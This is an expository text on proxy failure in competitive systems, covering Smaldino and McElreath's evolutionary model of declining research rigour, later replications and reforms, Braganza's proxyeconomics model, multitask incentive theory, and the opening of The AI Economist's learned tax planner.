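A lab can avoid missing any true hypothesis by supporting every hypothesis it tests, so the false-positive rate $\alpha$ goes to 1 as power $W$ goes to 1, and only effort keeps $\alpha$ down. All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.8/16, or 5%.

At each step, a lab begins a study with probability $1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$, where $e$ is its effort, so more careful labs start studies less often. One in ten new hypotheses is true. The lab publishes each positive result for a payoff of 1 and cannot publish negative results.

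The program then draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It draws another ten, and the one with the highest total payoff founds a new lab, which inherits its parent's power and effort. Each trait has a 1% chance of a small random change. No lab alters its own methods or cheats, so all change in the population comes from which labs get copied.

Smaldino and McElreath first held effort constant and let power evolve. Both power and the false-positive rate rose to 1, at which point labs supported every hypothesis and 90% of their findings were false. Nobody could get away with that in practice, so they next fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve. Over a million steps, averaged over 50 runs, effort fell from 75 towards its minimum, and the false discovery rate, the share of published findings that are false, rose steeply. The formulas show how large the advantage of low effort is. These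 are the expected results of one lab over 100 steps, about a lab's lifetime:

| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings | False findings | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

A lab at minimum effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as one at an effort of 75. The low-effort lab runs only 1.6 times as many studies, so most of the gain comes from its extra false positives. Smaldino and McElreath expect the result to hold as long as either negative results are harder to publish or low effort lets labs produce more.

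The careless lab also makes more true discoveries, 8 instead of 5, because it tests more hypotheses. If $G$ were the number of published true findings, the population would improve as effort fell. It gets worse only if $G$ also accounts for false findings, which is sensible here because a reader cannot tell which 8 of the 68 papers to believe.

The gap between proxy and goal comes from measurement, because a hiring committee that counts papers gives a false finding the same credit as a true one. In the earlier cases, an agent acted on such a gap. Here, selection spreads the methods that produce more papers, even if a lab is unaware that its methods produce more than its neighbours' do. A desire to do good science could slow the decline, but these labs have none. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) adds agents who value the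 goal and can partly resist selection.

### Does this happen in real science?

The model shows that good intentions are not enough to prevent the decline, but it cannot show how many real scientists have them. Smaldino and McElreath assume that most researchers are honestly trying to find things out, though they say the evidence is insufficient.

Since at least 1962, statisticians and psychologists have urged researchers to run studies with higher statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four, and there was no sign of improvement over the period. Meanwhile, competition for jobs grew. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had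 an average of 12.5 publications, while those hired in 2013 had 22.

Selection for output would produce this, but so would other causes. Researchers may choose small studies because they want more papers or because they cannot afford larger ones. The data also measure something different from the model's $W$, which stays at 0.8 while effort collapses. The two are linked because a lab can run a small study, which lowers statistical power, and still find support for its hypothesis by trying several analyses, which raises the false-positive rate. Smaldino and McElreath call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and they point out that many committees do read the papers.

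### Replication and punishment

The obvious remedy is for labs to repeat each other's studies. Further runs started with replications as 1% of studies and let this share evolve. The conditions strongly favoured replication. A lab could publish a replication whatever the result, and earned a payoff of 0.5 for doing so. A lab gained 0.1 if another lab confirmed its original finding, and lost 100, more than a careful lab would earn in its lifetime, if another lab failed to confirm it.

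Effort still collapsed, and Smaldino and McElreath reported that the share of replications rose slowly to about 8%, which was too small to help. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) showed that this part of their result was wrong. Kohrt and colleagues rebuilt the model in another programming language from its written description. The programmer did not look at the original code until the new version was running, and the original authors joined the project only later. The new version matched the original in four of the five sets of results. In the fifth, the share of replications rose to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again.

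The cause was a coding error. The original program always used the starting value of 1% instead of each lab's own replication rate. A lab's rate could mutate, but it had no effect on the lab's success. The rate rose slowly only because it started so close to zero that it had little room to fall.

Payoffs can explain the surge in replication. For a lab with an effort of 75, a new study has only a 12.5% chance of a publishable result, while a replication is certain to earn 0.5. Replication therefore has four times the expected payoff per study, before counting any later bonus or penalty. Because a lab can publish a replication whatever it finds, care only slows it down. Selection therefore favours quick, sloppy replications, which partly caused the decline in effort. As effort falls, more new studies come out positive. By the same calculation, new research has a higher payoff than replication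 once effort is below about 3.6, and the labs return to it. The false-positive rate ended at 0.67, the value for minimum effort.

This agrees with an earlier mathematical model in which labs do not evolve. In *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, McElreath and Smaldino (2015) found that replication can gradually separate true hypotheses from false ones, but that whatever makes first findings unreliable also makes replications unreliable.

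Smaldino and McElreath also tried forcing labs to replicate. When replications made up a quarter or even half of all studies, effort fell more slowly but still fell to its minimum. The coding error does not affect these runs, because each lab's replication rate stayed at its starting value.

A penalty of 100 papers for each exposed false finding does not deter careless work. To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath compared careful labs (effort 75) with careless labs (effort 15) in a version of their model without evolution. When replication was common enough, the careful labs had the higher average payoff, but the highest payoffs still went to careless labs that had escaped detection. Suppose, for illustration, that other labs expose 5% of all false findings. A careless lab with 20 papers, 14 of them false, can expect a payoff of about -50, while a careful lab with 8 papers, 3 of them false,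 can expect about -7. Yet the careless lab has a 49% chance that nobody exposes any of its false findings. If five of the ten labs in a draw are careless, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them has escaped detection, and with about 20 papers it will usually have the highest payoff in the draw.

The failure of punishment therefore depends on a rule that rewards only the top scorer in each draw. This rule may describe academic hiring fairly well, since there are many candidates for each post. In a later version of the model, each lab's chance of reproducing was proportional to its publications. The results were only slightly milder, but that version had no penalty for failed replications. Punishment might still work better where a good average record is enough to get a job.

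### Lotteries, negative results and peer review

Because hiring rules are slow to change, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) asked in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* whether funders and journals could stop the decline while universities kept hiring by publication count. Their model keeps the 100 labs and the rule that the most published lab in a random sample founds the next one. A lab's rigour is now measured only by its false-positive rate, which starts at 5% and is inherited. Careful work no longer takes longer, but each study costs one unit of money, and a lab that has spent its initial 10 units needs a grant. At each step, ten labs apply and one wins.

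When the funder chose the applicant with the most publications, false discoveries rose without limit. A lottery among the applicants slowed the rise but led to the same result. Prolific labs lost their advantage in winning grants, but they still founded most of the new labs. When the funder always chose the most rigorous applicant, false discoveries stayed rare as long as grants were small. A grant that paid for 85 studies let a lab that was lucky early on publish for a long time without having to show rigour again.

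Journals in the model could help in two ways, and neither did much by itself unless it was close to perfect. One was to publish negative results, which takes away the advantage of false positives. But if journals publish 90% of negative results, a lab that supports every false hypothesis still gets about 9% more papers out of each study than a lab with a false-positive rate of 5%, and over many generations that is enough to displace the more rigorous lab. Rigorous labs could compete only when negative results counted almost exactly as much as positive ones.

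Smaldino and colleagues could also improve peer review in the model, so that reviewers blocked a given share of wrong results. When reviewers catch 90% of errors, the share of false findings in the published work of a lab that finds support for every hypothesis falls from 92% to 53%. But that lab still publishes about twice as much as the rigorous one, so its methods spread. Under strong but imperfect peer review, the simulated literature improved while the average lab did not. They worry that real reforms could have the same result, leaving science dependent on filters such as peer review. If something disrupted those filters, journals would quickly fill with bad research.

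Rewards for rigour were much more effective. When grants were small, the funder needed to give only about 20% of them to the most rigorous applicants and could award the rest at random. A lottery open only to labs with a false positive rate below a set limit also worked. Even with a lax limit of 30%, the false discovery rate was in many cases 60% lower than under a pure lottery. Better peer review and publishing more negative results helped further, and mattered more as grants grew larger.

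There are two reasons to discount these figures. Smaldino and colleagues think the reforms would probably achieve less if careful work were slower, as it was in the original model. More importantly, the simulated funder knows every lab's exact false-positive rate, while a real funder would have to rely on signs of rigour, such as shared data or a plan registered before the study. Smaldino and colleagues warn that labs could adopt these signs without being more rigorous, and the funder would then be rewarding another proxy. A score for rigour may still be a better proxy than a count of papers, but the model does not test that, because its labs cannot fake rigour.

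### When care also improves the choice of hypothesis

All these simulations treat the supply of true hypotheses as fixed. A lab draws from a bag in which one in ten is true, and all its effort goes into testing. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this assumption. In their model, effort also goes into theory and reading, which help a lab to pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. The probability that a chosen hypothesis is true is

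$$P(T) = \frac{b_0 + b_1(e-1)}{e},$$

which rises from $b_0$ at the minimum effort of 1 towards $b_1$ at very high effort. In their main example $b_0$ is 1% and $b_1$ is 25%. They also changed the formulas for testing so that greater care can make a lab miss some true effects. As before, labs can publish only positive results, and effort slows them down.

Effort collapsed, as in the original model, if all hypotheses were weak, with a 1% chance of being true. It also collapsed if all were strong, with a 25% chance. But when labs had to work to find the strong ones, effort rose and false positives became rare. Having to search for good hypotheses led to better science than having them freely available because the search gave careful labs an advantage. If every lab has good hypotheses anyway, care only takes time and reduces the number of publishable results.

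Good science is not the only stable outcome, since a population that starts with very low effort still falls to minimum effort. The following figures assume that testing never misses a true effect, that the lowest possible false-positive rate is 4%, and that effort slows labs as much as it did in the original model. A lab at minimum effort finds support for every hypothesis it tests and publishes one paper per step, 99% of them false. A lab with an effort of 7 publishes 0.21 papers per step, about 14% of them false. The careful lab survives because a slightly less careful one publishes less. At an effort of 2, a lab publishes 0.19 papers per step, as its hypotheses are weaker and it still tests them carefully enough to find that most are false.

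Selection for publications therefore keeps effort high only if methods change in small steps. A lab that gave up all care at once would publish almost five times as much as its rivals. In this model, low effort also reduces true discoveries from about 0.18 per step to 0.01, so the careless state would no longer look better if $G$ counted only true findings.

Replication is more useful here than in the original model. It did not produce good science without theory, but could with it. In one setting, effort collapsed without replication and rose when labs devoted a tenth of their work to it. Better methods, better theory and more replication can partly substitute for each other. Policy has to set the replication rate, however. When labs' replication rates could evolve and failed replications carried a very large penalty, labs almost stopped replicating, and in some cases a high replication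 rate even moved a careful population to the careless state.

Stewart and Plotkin conclude that pressure to publish can produce excellent science in a field with good enough theory and methods. This weakens Smaldino and McElreath's claim that existing incentives will necessarily degrade research, but their argument could still hold in fields where theory gives little help in choosing what to test. Those fields may include much of the social science that worried them. The disagreement largely depends on how much effort improves the choice of hypotheses in real fields, and neither model includes data on that.

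### Who finds a shortcut and how it spreads

In these evolutionary models, careless methods appear by random mutation, so nobody has to discover them, and any lab in the population can be the parent of a new one. The preprint *Understanding Proxy Failure* examines why shortcuts keep emerging and spreading when agents have to discover them and learn from each other through a network. It defines a shortcut as something that lets an agent raise the proxy without truly advancing the system's goals. Its agents use reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to prefer those that have brought rewards. Seven simulated experiments vary the agents, the way they learn from each other, and the network that connects them.

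Agents were more likely to discover a shortcut if they had weaker prior knowledge, explored more, or planned further ahead. The first two effects are easy to understand, since an agent that already knows an accepted way to earn rewards has less reason to look for another. The effect of planning is more worrying because it suggests that more capable agents may find more shortcuts.

Whether a shortcut spread depended on other agents. Frequency-biased learners, which tend to do what is common around them, tended to abandon shortcuts when they had many neighbours, probably because few of those neighbours used a new shortcut at first. The early success or failure of a pioneer, an agent that found a shortcut early, also had cascading effects on whether others adopted it. Two groups with the same proxy and the same kinds of agent could therefore behave differently if a pioneer happened to succeed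 in only one of them.

Shortcuts spread more readily in dense networks, where a large share of the possible links exist, and in highly modular ones, whose groups have many links inside them and few between them. Clustering, the tendency of an agent's contacts to be linked to each other, made no significant difference. The result for dense networks seems to conflict with the one for frequency-biased learners, since agents in a dense network have many neighbours. A likely explanation is that density helps shortcuts spread when agents copy what works but hinders them when agents copy what is common. Modularity may help because a shortcut can become the norm in a small group long before it is common elsewhere.

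Shortcuts spread faster and lasted longer when the first agents to use them were hubs. Other agents in this model adopted the hubs' behaviour, whereas most users in Schrama and colleagues' model of a shared resource did the opposite of what the hubs did.

The preprint concludes that proxy failure depends on how agents think, learn from each other and connect, as well as on how badly the proxy is designed. How far this is true depends on how hard the shortcut is to find. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, mutation keeps producing slightly less careful labs, and selection favours each of them. Stopping any one lab from finding a careless method would only delay the decline, so a remedy has to change what labs are rewarded for. If a shortcut is rare and takes some skill to discover, the first few agents to try it can determine whether it spreads. It would then make sense to look most closely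 at the methods of the best-connected labs, because their students and imitators spread those methods furthest.

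## Competition on an imperfect score among agents who also value the goal

Smaldino and McElreath's model gives labs no preference for true findings, though most real scientists presumably have one. Braganza built his model to find out how much difference such a preference makes. His agents also compete on a proxy and pass on their methods if they win, but they value the goal for its own sake and decide how hard to work. He intends the model to cover schools, hospitals and markets as well as science, and calls the general approach "proxyeconomics".

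### Effort, practice and the goal angle

An agent's effort $e$ is how hard it works, and its practice is what it works on. For example, a teacher whose school ranks staff by exam results can drill her pupils on past papers, teach them the subject, or do some of each.

Braganza treats every practice as a direction in a plane, which he calls the practice space. One axis stands for the proxy and the other for the goal, and the angle between them is the goal angle $\gamma$. The practice angle $\theta$ is how far an agent's practice points away from the proxy axis. A purely proxy-oriented agent has $\theta = 0$, and a purely goal-oriented one has $\theta = \gamma$. What an agent contributes to the proxy and to the goal is

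$$V^p = e\cos\theta, \qquad V^g = e\cos(\gamma - \theta).$$

The goal angle $\gamma$ describes how easily agents can raise the proxy without serving the goal. One unit of effort aimed purely at the proxy adds $\cos\gamma$ to the goal. This contribution falls from one unit at 0°, where the proxy and goal axes coincide and the proxy is perfect, to zero at 90°.

Suppose that $\gamma = 45°$ and two agents each put in an effort of 10. The purely proxy-oriented agent produces a proxy value of 10 and a goal value of 7.1, while the purely goal-oriented agent produces a proxy value of 7.1 and a goal value of 10. To match its rival's proxy value, the goal-oriented agent needs an effort of 14.1. The cost of effort is $e^2/t$, where $t$ is the agent's talent, so if both agents have a talent of 10, the cost is 10 for the proxy-oriented agent and 20 for the goal-oriented agent. The goal-oriented agent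 would then also contribute 14.1 to the goal, twice as much as its rival, but this gives it no advantage in the competition.

If every agent has to reach the same proxy value $P$, an agent with practice angle $\theta$ contributes

$$V^g = P\,(\cos\gamma + \sin\gamma\,\tan\theta)$$

to the goal. With $\gamma = 45°$, this falls from $1.41P$ to $0.71P$ as practices turn from the goal towards the proxy. The goal loses half its value, and nobody who looks only at the scores would notice.

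At $\gamma = 135°$, effort aimed at the proxy reduces the goal value, and more effort reduces it further. A purely proxy-oriented agent with an effort of 10 produces a goal value of -7.1.

A large goal angle can go unnoticed for a long time. If $\gamma = 90°$ but every agent has $\theta = 45°$, each agent's proxy value equals its goal value, so the scores measure the goal perfectly. This stops being true when an agent finds a practice closer to the proxy axis.

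### One step of the model

Braganza usually simulated 100 agents. Each agent starts with no effort, a random practice angle between 0 and $\gamma$, and a talent drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Every step has a decision phase and an evolution phase.

In the decision phase, the agents take turns in random order. Each one sees everybody's current scores and the survival threshold $S$, the score that separates winners from losers. The intensity of competition, $c$, is the share of agents who lose. At $c = 0.9$, only the top 10% are winners. The agent considers eleven changes to its effort, from -10 to +10, and picks the one that gives it the highest utility:

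$$U = g\,V^g + R(V^p - S) - \frac{e^2}{t}.$$

The parameter $g$ is the strength of the intrinsic motive, or how much the agent cares about its contribution to the goal. The function $R$ is the agent's feeling about its rank. It comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point:

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

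Agents are loss-averse. Falling one unit short of the threshold reduces an agent's utility 2.25 times as much as exceeding the threshold by one unit increases it. The exponent makes each additional unit of distance from the threshold matter slightly less, so an agent far below the threshold gains less from a small improvement than one just below it.

In the evolution phase, each loser has a fixed chance, usually 10%, of leaving the profession. For every agent that leaves, the program picks a winner at random to produce an offspring, much as a successful professional trains a successor. The offspring inherits its parent's practice angle with a small random change (standard deviation 2°) and gets a new random talent. On average, one agent leaves per step at $c = 0.1$ and nine leave at $c = 0.9$.

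Selection depends only on the proxy, so the goal can affect the system only because agents who value it work harder when their practice serves it.

### Goal-oriented agents give up first

An agent just below the threshold has a strong reason to work harder, but if it succeeds, it raises the threshold for the others. They then work harder too, until some of them find that keeping up costs more than it is worth. The utility formula gives the best effort for an agent with a talent of 10 and no intrinsic motive ($g = 0$), when $\gamma = 45°$ and the threshold is fixed:

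| Survival threshold | Practice | Effort | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | purely proxy-oriented | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 5 | purely goal-oriented | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 10 | purely proxy-oriented | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 10 | purely goal-oriented | 5.6 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

At the lower threshold, the goal-oriented agent works harder than its rival to stay in the competition, which benefits the goal. At the higher threshold, it would need an effort of 14.1 to stay competitive, so it accepts losing and puts in much less effort. The goal-oriented agent gives up once the threshold is above about 6, while the proxy-oriented agent keeps competing until about 11.

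Braganza's simulations show the same reversal. Agents with the most goal-oriented practices were the most motivated when competition was mild and among the least motivated when it was intense, even if they were talented. Some agents who lost the competition contributed more to the goal than many who won.

A high score could therefore come from either talent or a proxy-oriented practice. Competition selected for both, so it partly did what its defenders hope for. But offspring inherited only the practice, so the bias towards the proxy built up over the generations and the advantage in talent did not.

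After 100 steps with $\gamma = 45°$ and no intrinsic motive, average proxy value and average goal value both peaked at a competition of about 0.6. With less competition, agents had little reason to work, and with more, too many gave up. When Braganza switched selection off, the peak moved only to about 0.7, so it comes mainly from how agents choose their effort. The agents' average utility, however, fell as competition rose and was negative at $c = 0.9$, where up to 90% of them were below the threshold.

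As the proxy got worse, the level of competition that maximised the average goal value moved away from the level that maximised the average score. At $\gamma = 90°$, the average score still peaked at a competition level of about 0.6, but the average goal value peaked at a much lower level. A ministry that saw only the scores would therefore choose a level of competition that was far too high. When the goal angle was well above 90°, competition could push the average goal value below zero.

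### Where the slide towards the proxy stops

With no intrinsic motive, practices moved steadily towards the proxy, as they did in Smaldino and McElreath's model. To see whether caring about the goal could stop this, Braganza set $g$ to 1, kept $\gamma$ at 45° and ran the model for 10,000 steps. The average practice angle fell and then settled well above zero. It settled at about the same angle at every level of competition, but got there sooner when competition was stronger.

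An agent whose practice is closer to the proxy axis needs less effort for the same score, but it has less reason to work because its work does less for the goal. Beyond a certain angle, this loss of motivation lowers its score by more than the easier practice raises it. Selection then removes such agents, which stops the shift towards the proxy.

A simpler calculation, which is not in Braganza's paper, gives the stopping point as a formula. Replace the feeling about rank with a constant reward $k$ for each unit of proxy. An agent then chooses the effort

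$$e = \frac{t}{2}\,\big[k\cos\theta + g\cos(\gamma - \theta)\big],$$

and its score is $e\cos\theta$. Selection favours the practice with the highest score, which satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{g\sin\gamma}{k + g\cos\gamma}.$$

If $g = 0$, the practice angle goes to zero. If $\gamma = 45°$ and both $k$ and $g$ equal 1, it stops at 11.25°. An agent with a talent of 10 scores 8.9 at this angle and contributes 7.5 to the goal, while a purely proxy-oriented agent with the same talent scores 8.5 and contributes 6.0. The formula contains neither talent nor the number of losers. This agrees with Braganza's runs, where $\gamma$ and $g$ determined where practices settled, while the spread of talent and the number of agents only affected how much the results varied.

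In another set of runs, agents could change their practice angle as well as their effort at every step. They settled almost at once, at an angle about twice as large as before. The simpler calculation gives a factor of exactly two. An agent that chooses its own practice picks the direction that satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{g\sin\gamma}{k + g\cos\gamma},$$

which is 22.5° in the example. There it scores 8.5 and also contributes 8.5 to the goal. It gives up some of its score because it values the goal directly, whereas selection "values" the goal only as far as caring about it raises the score. In these runs, selection had little effect, because agents kept correcting whatever practice they had inherited.

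Real professions are probably somewhere between these two versions. A new teacher, for example, adopts many habits from colleagues but can drop some of them. If most professions are like this, giving professionals more freedom over how they work should help achieve the goal, as long as they care about it.

Braganza calls the resulting state lock-in. Every agent values the goal and knows that it could contribute more, yet the system stays where it is. If one agent turned towards the goal while the others did not, it would need more effort to reach the same score and would be more likely to lose its place. He sees the same pattern in standardised tests and the journal impact factor, which rates journals by how often others cite their articles. Both have long remained in use despite widespread complaints.

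He adds a second reason for such inertia, which is not in the simulation. People who did well under a proxy often decide what counts as success for the next generation. Successful academics, for example, largely decide what good research is. He also suggests that lock-in helps explain why governments have done so little about climate change, but this is only an analogy because the model includes nothing specific to climate policy.

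In the 10,000-step runs, goal performance peaked at a competition level of only about 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the short runs. But agents in the long runs also had an intrinsic motive, which agents in the short runs that gave the 0.6 figure lacked. Agents who care about the goal would work even without competition, and this alone could lower the best level, so the comparison doesn't establish that competition becomes more harmful over time. In the long runs, raising competition above 0.2 left practices about the same and made agents work less and feel worse.

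### Weaker rewards for worse measures

Braganza took from economics the idea of agents who divide their effort between two aims, which economists call multitasking. In the classic paper on the subject, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why most employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer has a good, objective measure of output. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

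Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when tasks compete for an employee's time, rewarding one takes effort away from the others. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be on the tasks that compete with it, and in some cases the best contract is a fixed wage.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), Holmstrom gave the example of a salesperson who can sell more or look after the firm's reputation. The firm can count sales exactly but can only estimate reputation from noisy customer feedback. If both tasks take up the same hours and the firm needs both, it has to reward them at the same rate, or the salesperson will work only on the one that pays better. But a strong reward based on noisy feedback makes the salesperson's pay depend on luck. The firm therefore has to keep both rewards weak, and if it has no measure of reputation at all, it should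 reward neither. The salesperson may still do a fair amount of work, since most people would rather do something than nothing.

A firm can have a bad goal angle even if it measures everything exactly, so noise is a separate problem. Holmstrom credits the analysis of misaligned measures to the economist George Baker. In his example, the employer values only task 1, but the performance measure is $e_1 + e_2$, where task 2 is manipulation. Suppose that each task costs the employee $e^2/2$. If the employer pays $\alpha$ per unit of the measure, the employee does $\alpha$ units of each task. The employer gets a value of $\alpha$, and the effort costs $\alpha^2$ in total. At $\alpha = 1$, the cost equals the benefit. The best reward is $\alpha = 0.5$, which leaves a gain of 0.25.

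The same calculation works in Braganza's practice space. If agents care only about pay and can choose any practice, they put all their effort into the proxy, and the best reward per unit of proxy is $\cos\gamma$. That is 1 for a perfect proxy, 0.71 at 45° and zero at 90°. (Holmstrom's measure also makes an angle of 45° with the goal, but it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, which is why the best reward in his example is 0.5.)

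Braganza regards his findings as consistent with the advice to use weaker incentives for worse measures, but his measure of competition is not the same as the strength of a reward. In the simpler calculation above, $k$ is the strength of the reward, and halving it from 1 to 0.5 moves the stopping point from 11.25° to 15.2°, closer to the goal. Competition mainly moves the threshold, so it changed how fast the slide happened but not where it ended. A school would therefore improve its teaching more in the long run by reducing the bonus for high scores than by giving a smaller bonus to a larger share of its teachers.

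The economic models also include an employer, who chooses the rewards and loses money by choosing badly. Competition between firms limits these bad choices, but Braganza points out that nothing comparable removes a bad way of running science as a whole.

An employer can also choose whom to hire. In the model in *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026), firms do best when they hire managers who care more than the owners do about whatever is hard to measure. The firm can then use strong rewards for what it measures well and rely on the manager's own preferences for the rest. This would explain why some firms that are committed to environmental and social aims hire chief executives who share those aims but link little of their pay to them. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for investors who want both financial returns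 and social impact.

In Braganza's terms, such a firm selects people with a high $g$. His model does not allow this, because every agent, old or new, has the same $g$.

### How much depends on the intrinsic motive

Practices stop short of full proxy orientation only because $g$ is above zero. The main runs use a value of 1, which does not come from data, and Braganza says that nobody knows how strong moral motives are compared with competitive ones, especially among professionals whose careers are at stake. Laboratory experiments show that people do weigh moral considerations, but the stakes there are usually small on both sides.

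The agents also know exactly how much their work contributes to the goal, which real people seldom do. A teacher sees this year's exam results within months, but may never learn whether her pupils still understood the subject ten years later. Braganza points out that people tend to give less weight to consequences that are uncertain, distant or felt mainly by others, and contributions to a social goal are often all three. In practice, this would make $g$ smaller.

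Moral motives can favour the proxy, too. The head of a lab may use a questionable method because her staff will lose their jobs without the next grant. That harm is certain and close to her, unlike the harm to science, which is vague and spread over many people. Many people would think she was right to protect her staff. In the model, this would be an extra reward for the proxy, which moves practices closer to the proxy axis.

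Selection might also change the intrinsic motive, since people learn values as well as methods from their colleagues. With a good proxy, selection on scores could favour people who care about the goal. In Braganza's runs, adding an intrinsic motive raised scores for most goal angles below 90°, because agents worked harder and part of that work counted towards the proxy. With a bad proxy, the motive could lower scores, because agents who see that their work does harm do less of it. Somebody judging by scores would then conclude that caring about the goal was bad for performance. Competition would also tend to remove the people who care the most, although Braganza did not run a version in which $g$ varies.

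In other robustness checks, he varied one parameter at a time around several starting points, in more than 100 additional runs, and $\gamma$ and $g$ always determined where practices settled. They still did when he replaced the feeling about rank with a simple step, worth 1 to winners and -1 to losers, and when he made each winner's chance of having offspring proportional to its score.

The finding that moderate competition is best was less robust. It disappeared when Braganza combined this proportional selection with agents whose feelings changed linearly with rank, so that none became discouraged. Prospect theory has good experimental support for individuals, but it may not describe a company or a large lab. For such agents, the advice to keep competition moderate has weaker support than the claim that caring about the goal limits the slide away from it.

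Experiments in which people compete for prizes give the model some support. Participants tend to work hardest at intermediate levels of competition, and under strong competition they often split into a group that works very hard and a group that hardly tries. Both patterns appeared in the simulations, although Braganza had not designed the model to produce them. But both result from how agents choose their effort and appear even with selection switched off, so the experiments support that part of the model and not its predictions about where practices end up.

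As evidence for the end state, he cites the reviews of statistical power that Smaldino and McElreath collected. Power stayed low but did not collapse, which fits better with a decline in methods that has stopped than with one that continues to the worst possible methods. This evidence is weak, because tight research budgets could produce the same flat trend.

*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), a commentary on the later theory by John, Caldwell and colleagues, argues that a diverse and changing pool of agents limits the damage. Braganza's runs give little support to this claim, because larger random changes to his agents' practices made the agents more varied but did not change the angle at which they settled. However, his agents all compete on one proxy, whereas the commentary gives an important role to proxies made up of separate modules.

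### Measuring the goal angle

Applying the model to a real profession requires an estimate of $\gamma$. Braganza expects it to be closer to 90° than to 0° in many social systems, because complex systems offer more shortcuts, but he gives no measurement. The correlation between scores and results is not enough to estimate $\gamma$, because it depends on the practices people use now, while $\gamma$ also depends on those they could adopt.

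In principle, the goal angle can be calculated from a single practice. Suppose that an hour spent on some teaching method raises exam scores 90% as much as an hour of pure exam drill, and raises understanding 80% as much as an hour of the best possible teaching. The practice angle is then $\arccos 0.9$, or about 26°, and the method is another $\arccos 0.8$, or about 37°, away from the goal axis, so the goal angle would be about 63°. But the calculation requires a separate measure of understanding, as well as knowledge of what pure drill and the best possible teaching would achieve.

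A more direct way is to look at people who pursued only the score and see how their actions affected the goal. Holmstrom describes two such cases. In one, the American bank Wells Fargo rewarded its branch managers for selling additional products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the sales targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, very little for a bank of its size, which would suggest an angle of about 90°. But the bank then paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation, so for the bank the angle was well above 90°.

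The other case is the school system of Atlanta, Georgia, where investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Correcting answers teaches pupils nothing, which also suggests an angle of at least 90°, while drilling them for the test teaches them something and so suggests a smaller angle. A single goal angle is therefore a simplification, and the right value for a school depends on which shortcuts its teachers can get away with.

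Braganza's earlier preprint, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019), lists indicators that could show how far scientific practices have moved: how often other labs can reproduce a finding, how many papers journals retract, and how small the samples are. He adds that reproducibility is a useful check only while it plays a minor role in researchers' careers.

Braganza has also proposed predicting a proxy's distortions from how it is made, and then looking for them. For example, journals prefer positive results. He calculated that researchers who respond to this preference should split into two groups, one running studies with high statistical power and the other with low power, and that many findings should fail to replicate. Other researchers have found both patterns. This suggests that the proxy influences how scientists work, but this evidence gives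 at best their practice angle, not the goal angle. He suggests the same approach for markets, where researchers have already used automated searches of shopping websites to find designs that exploit known biases in customers' decisions.

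## Tax and reward rules aimed at a measurable target

In most of the earlier models, the group rule was fixed and only the agents adapted. Capital rules for banks, for example, kept the same formula through every boom and crash. But a government can also keep adjusting a rule to raise its own measure of success. It then optimises a measure as the agents do, and that measure can rise while the people under the rule become worse off.

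### A planner that learns to tax

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a learning program sets income tax in a small simulated economy. Four agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. A house earns the least skilled agent 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Each agent learns to maximise its utility, which rises with the coins it has accumulated and falls with the labour it has done. Without being told to specialise, the least skilled agents gather and sell materials, and the most skilled agent buys them and builds.

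A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the program divides the revenue equally among the agents. The planner can see how many coins each agent has, but not its skill or labour. It has to use the same rates for everyone, so it cannot tailor a difference reward to each agent.

The planner's target $G$ is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and for $n$ agents equality is

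$$\text{eq} = 1 - \frac{n}{n-1}\,\text{Gini},$$

where the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents have the same number of coins and 0 if one agent has them all.

Zheng and colleagues call their method two-level reinforcement learning. At the inner level, the agents learn to raise their utility under the current tax rates. At the outer level, the planner learns which rates raise the target, given how the agents respond. Changes at each level alter the learning problem at the other, which makes learning unstable. Agents that face high random taxes too early may never learn which kinds of work pay. The researchers therefore train them without taxes first, then gradually raise the highest permitted rate from 10% to 100%.

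The central banks in Goodhart's example relied on a relationship observed before they began acting on it. This planner learns from how agents behave under the tax rates it sets, so it can allow for their responses as long as the simulation includes them.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three alternatives: no taxes (the "free market"), rates based on the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula sets the tax rate at income $z$ to

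$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - w(z)}{1 - w(z) + \alpha(z)\,e(z)}.$$

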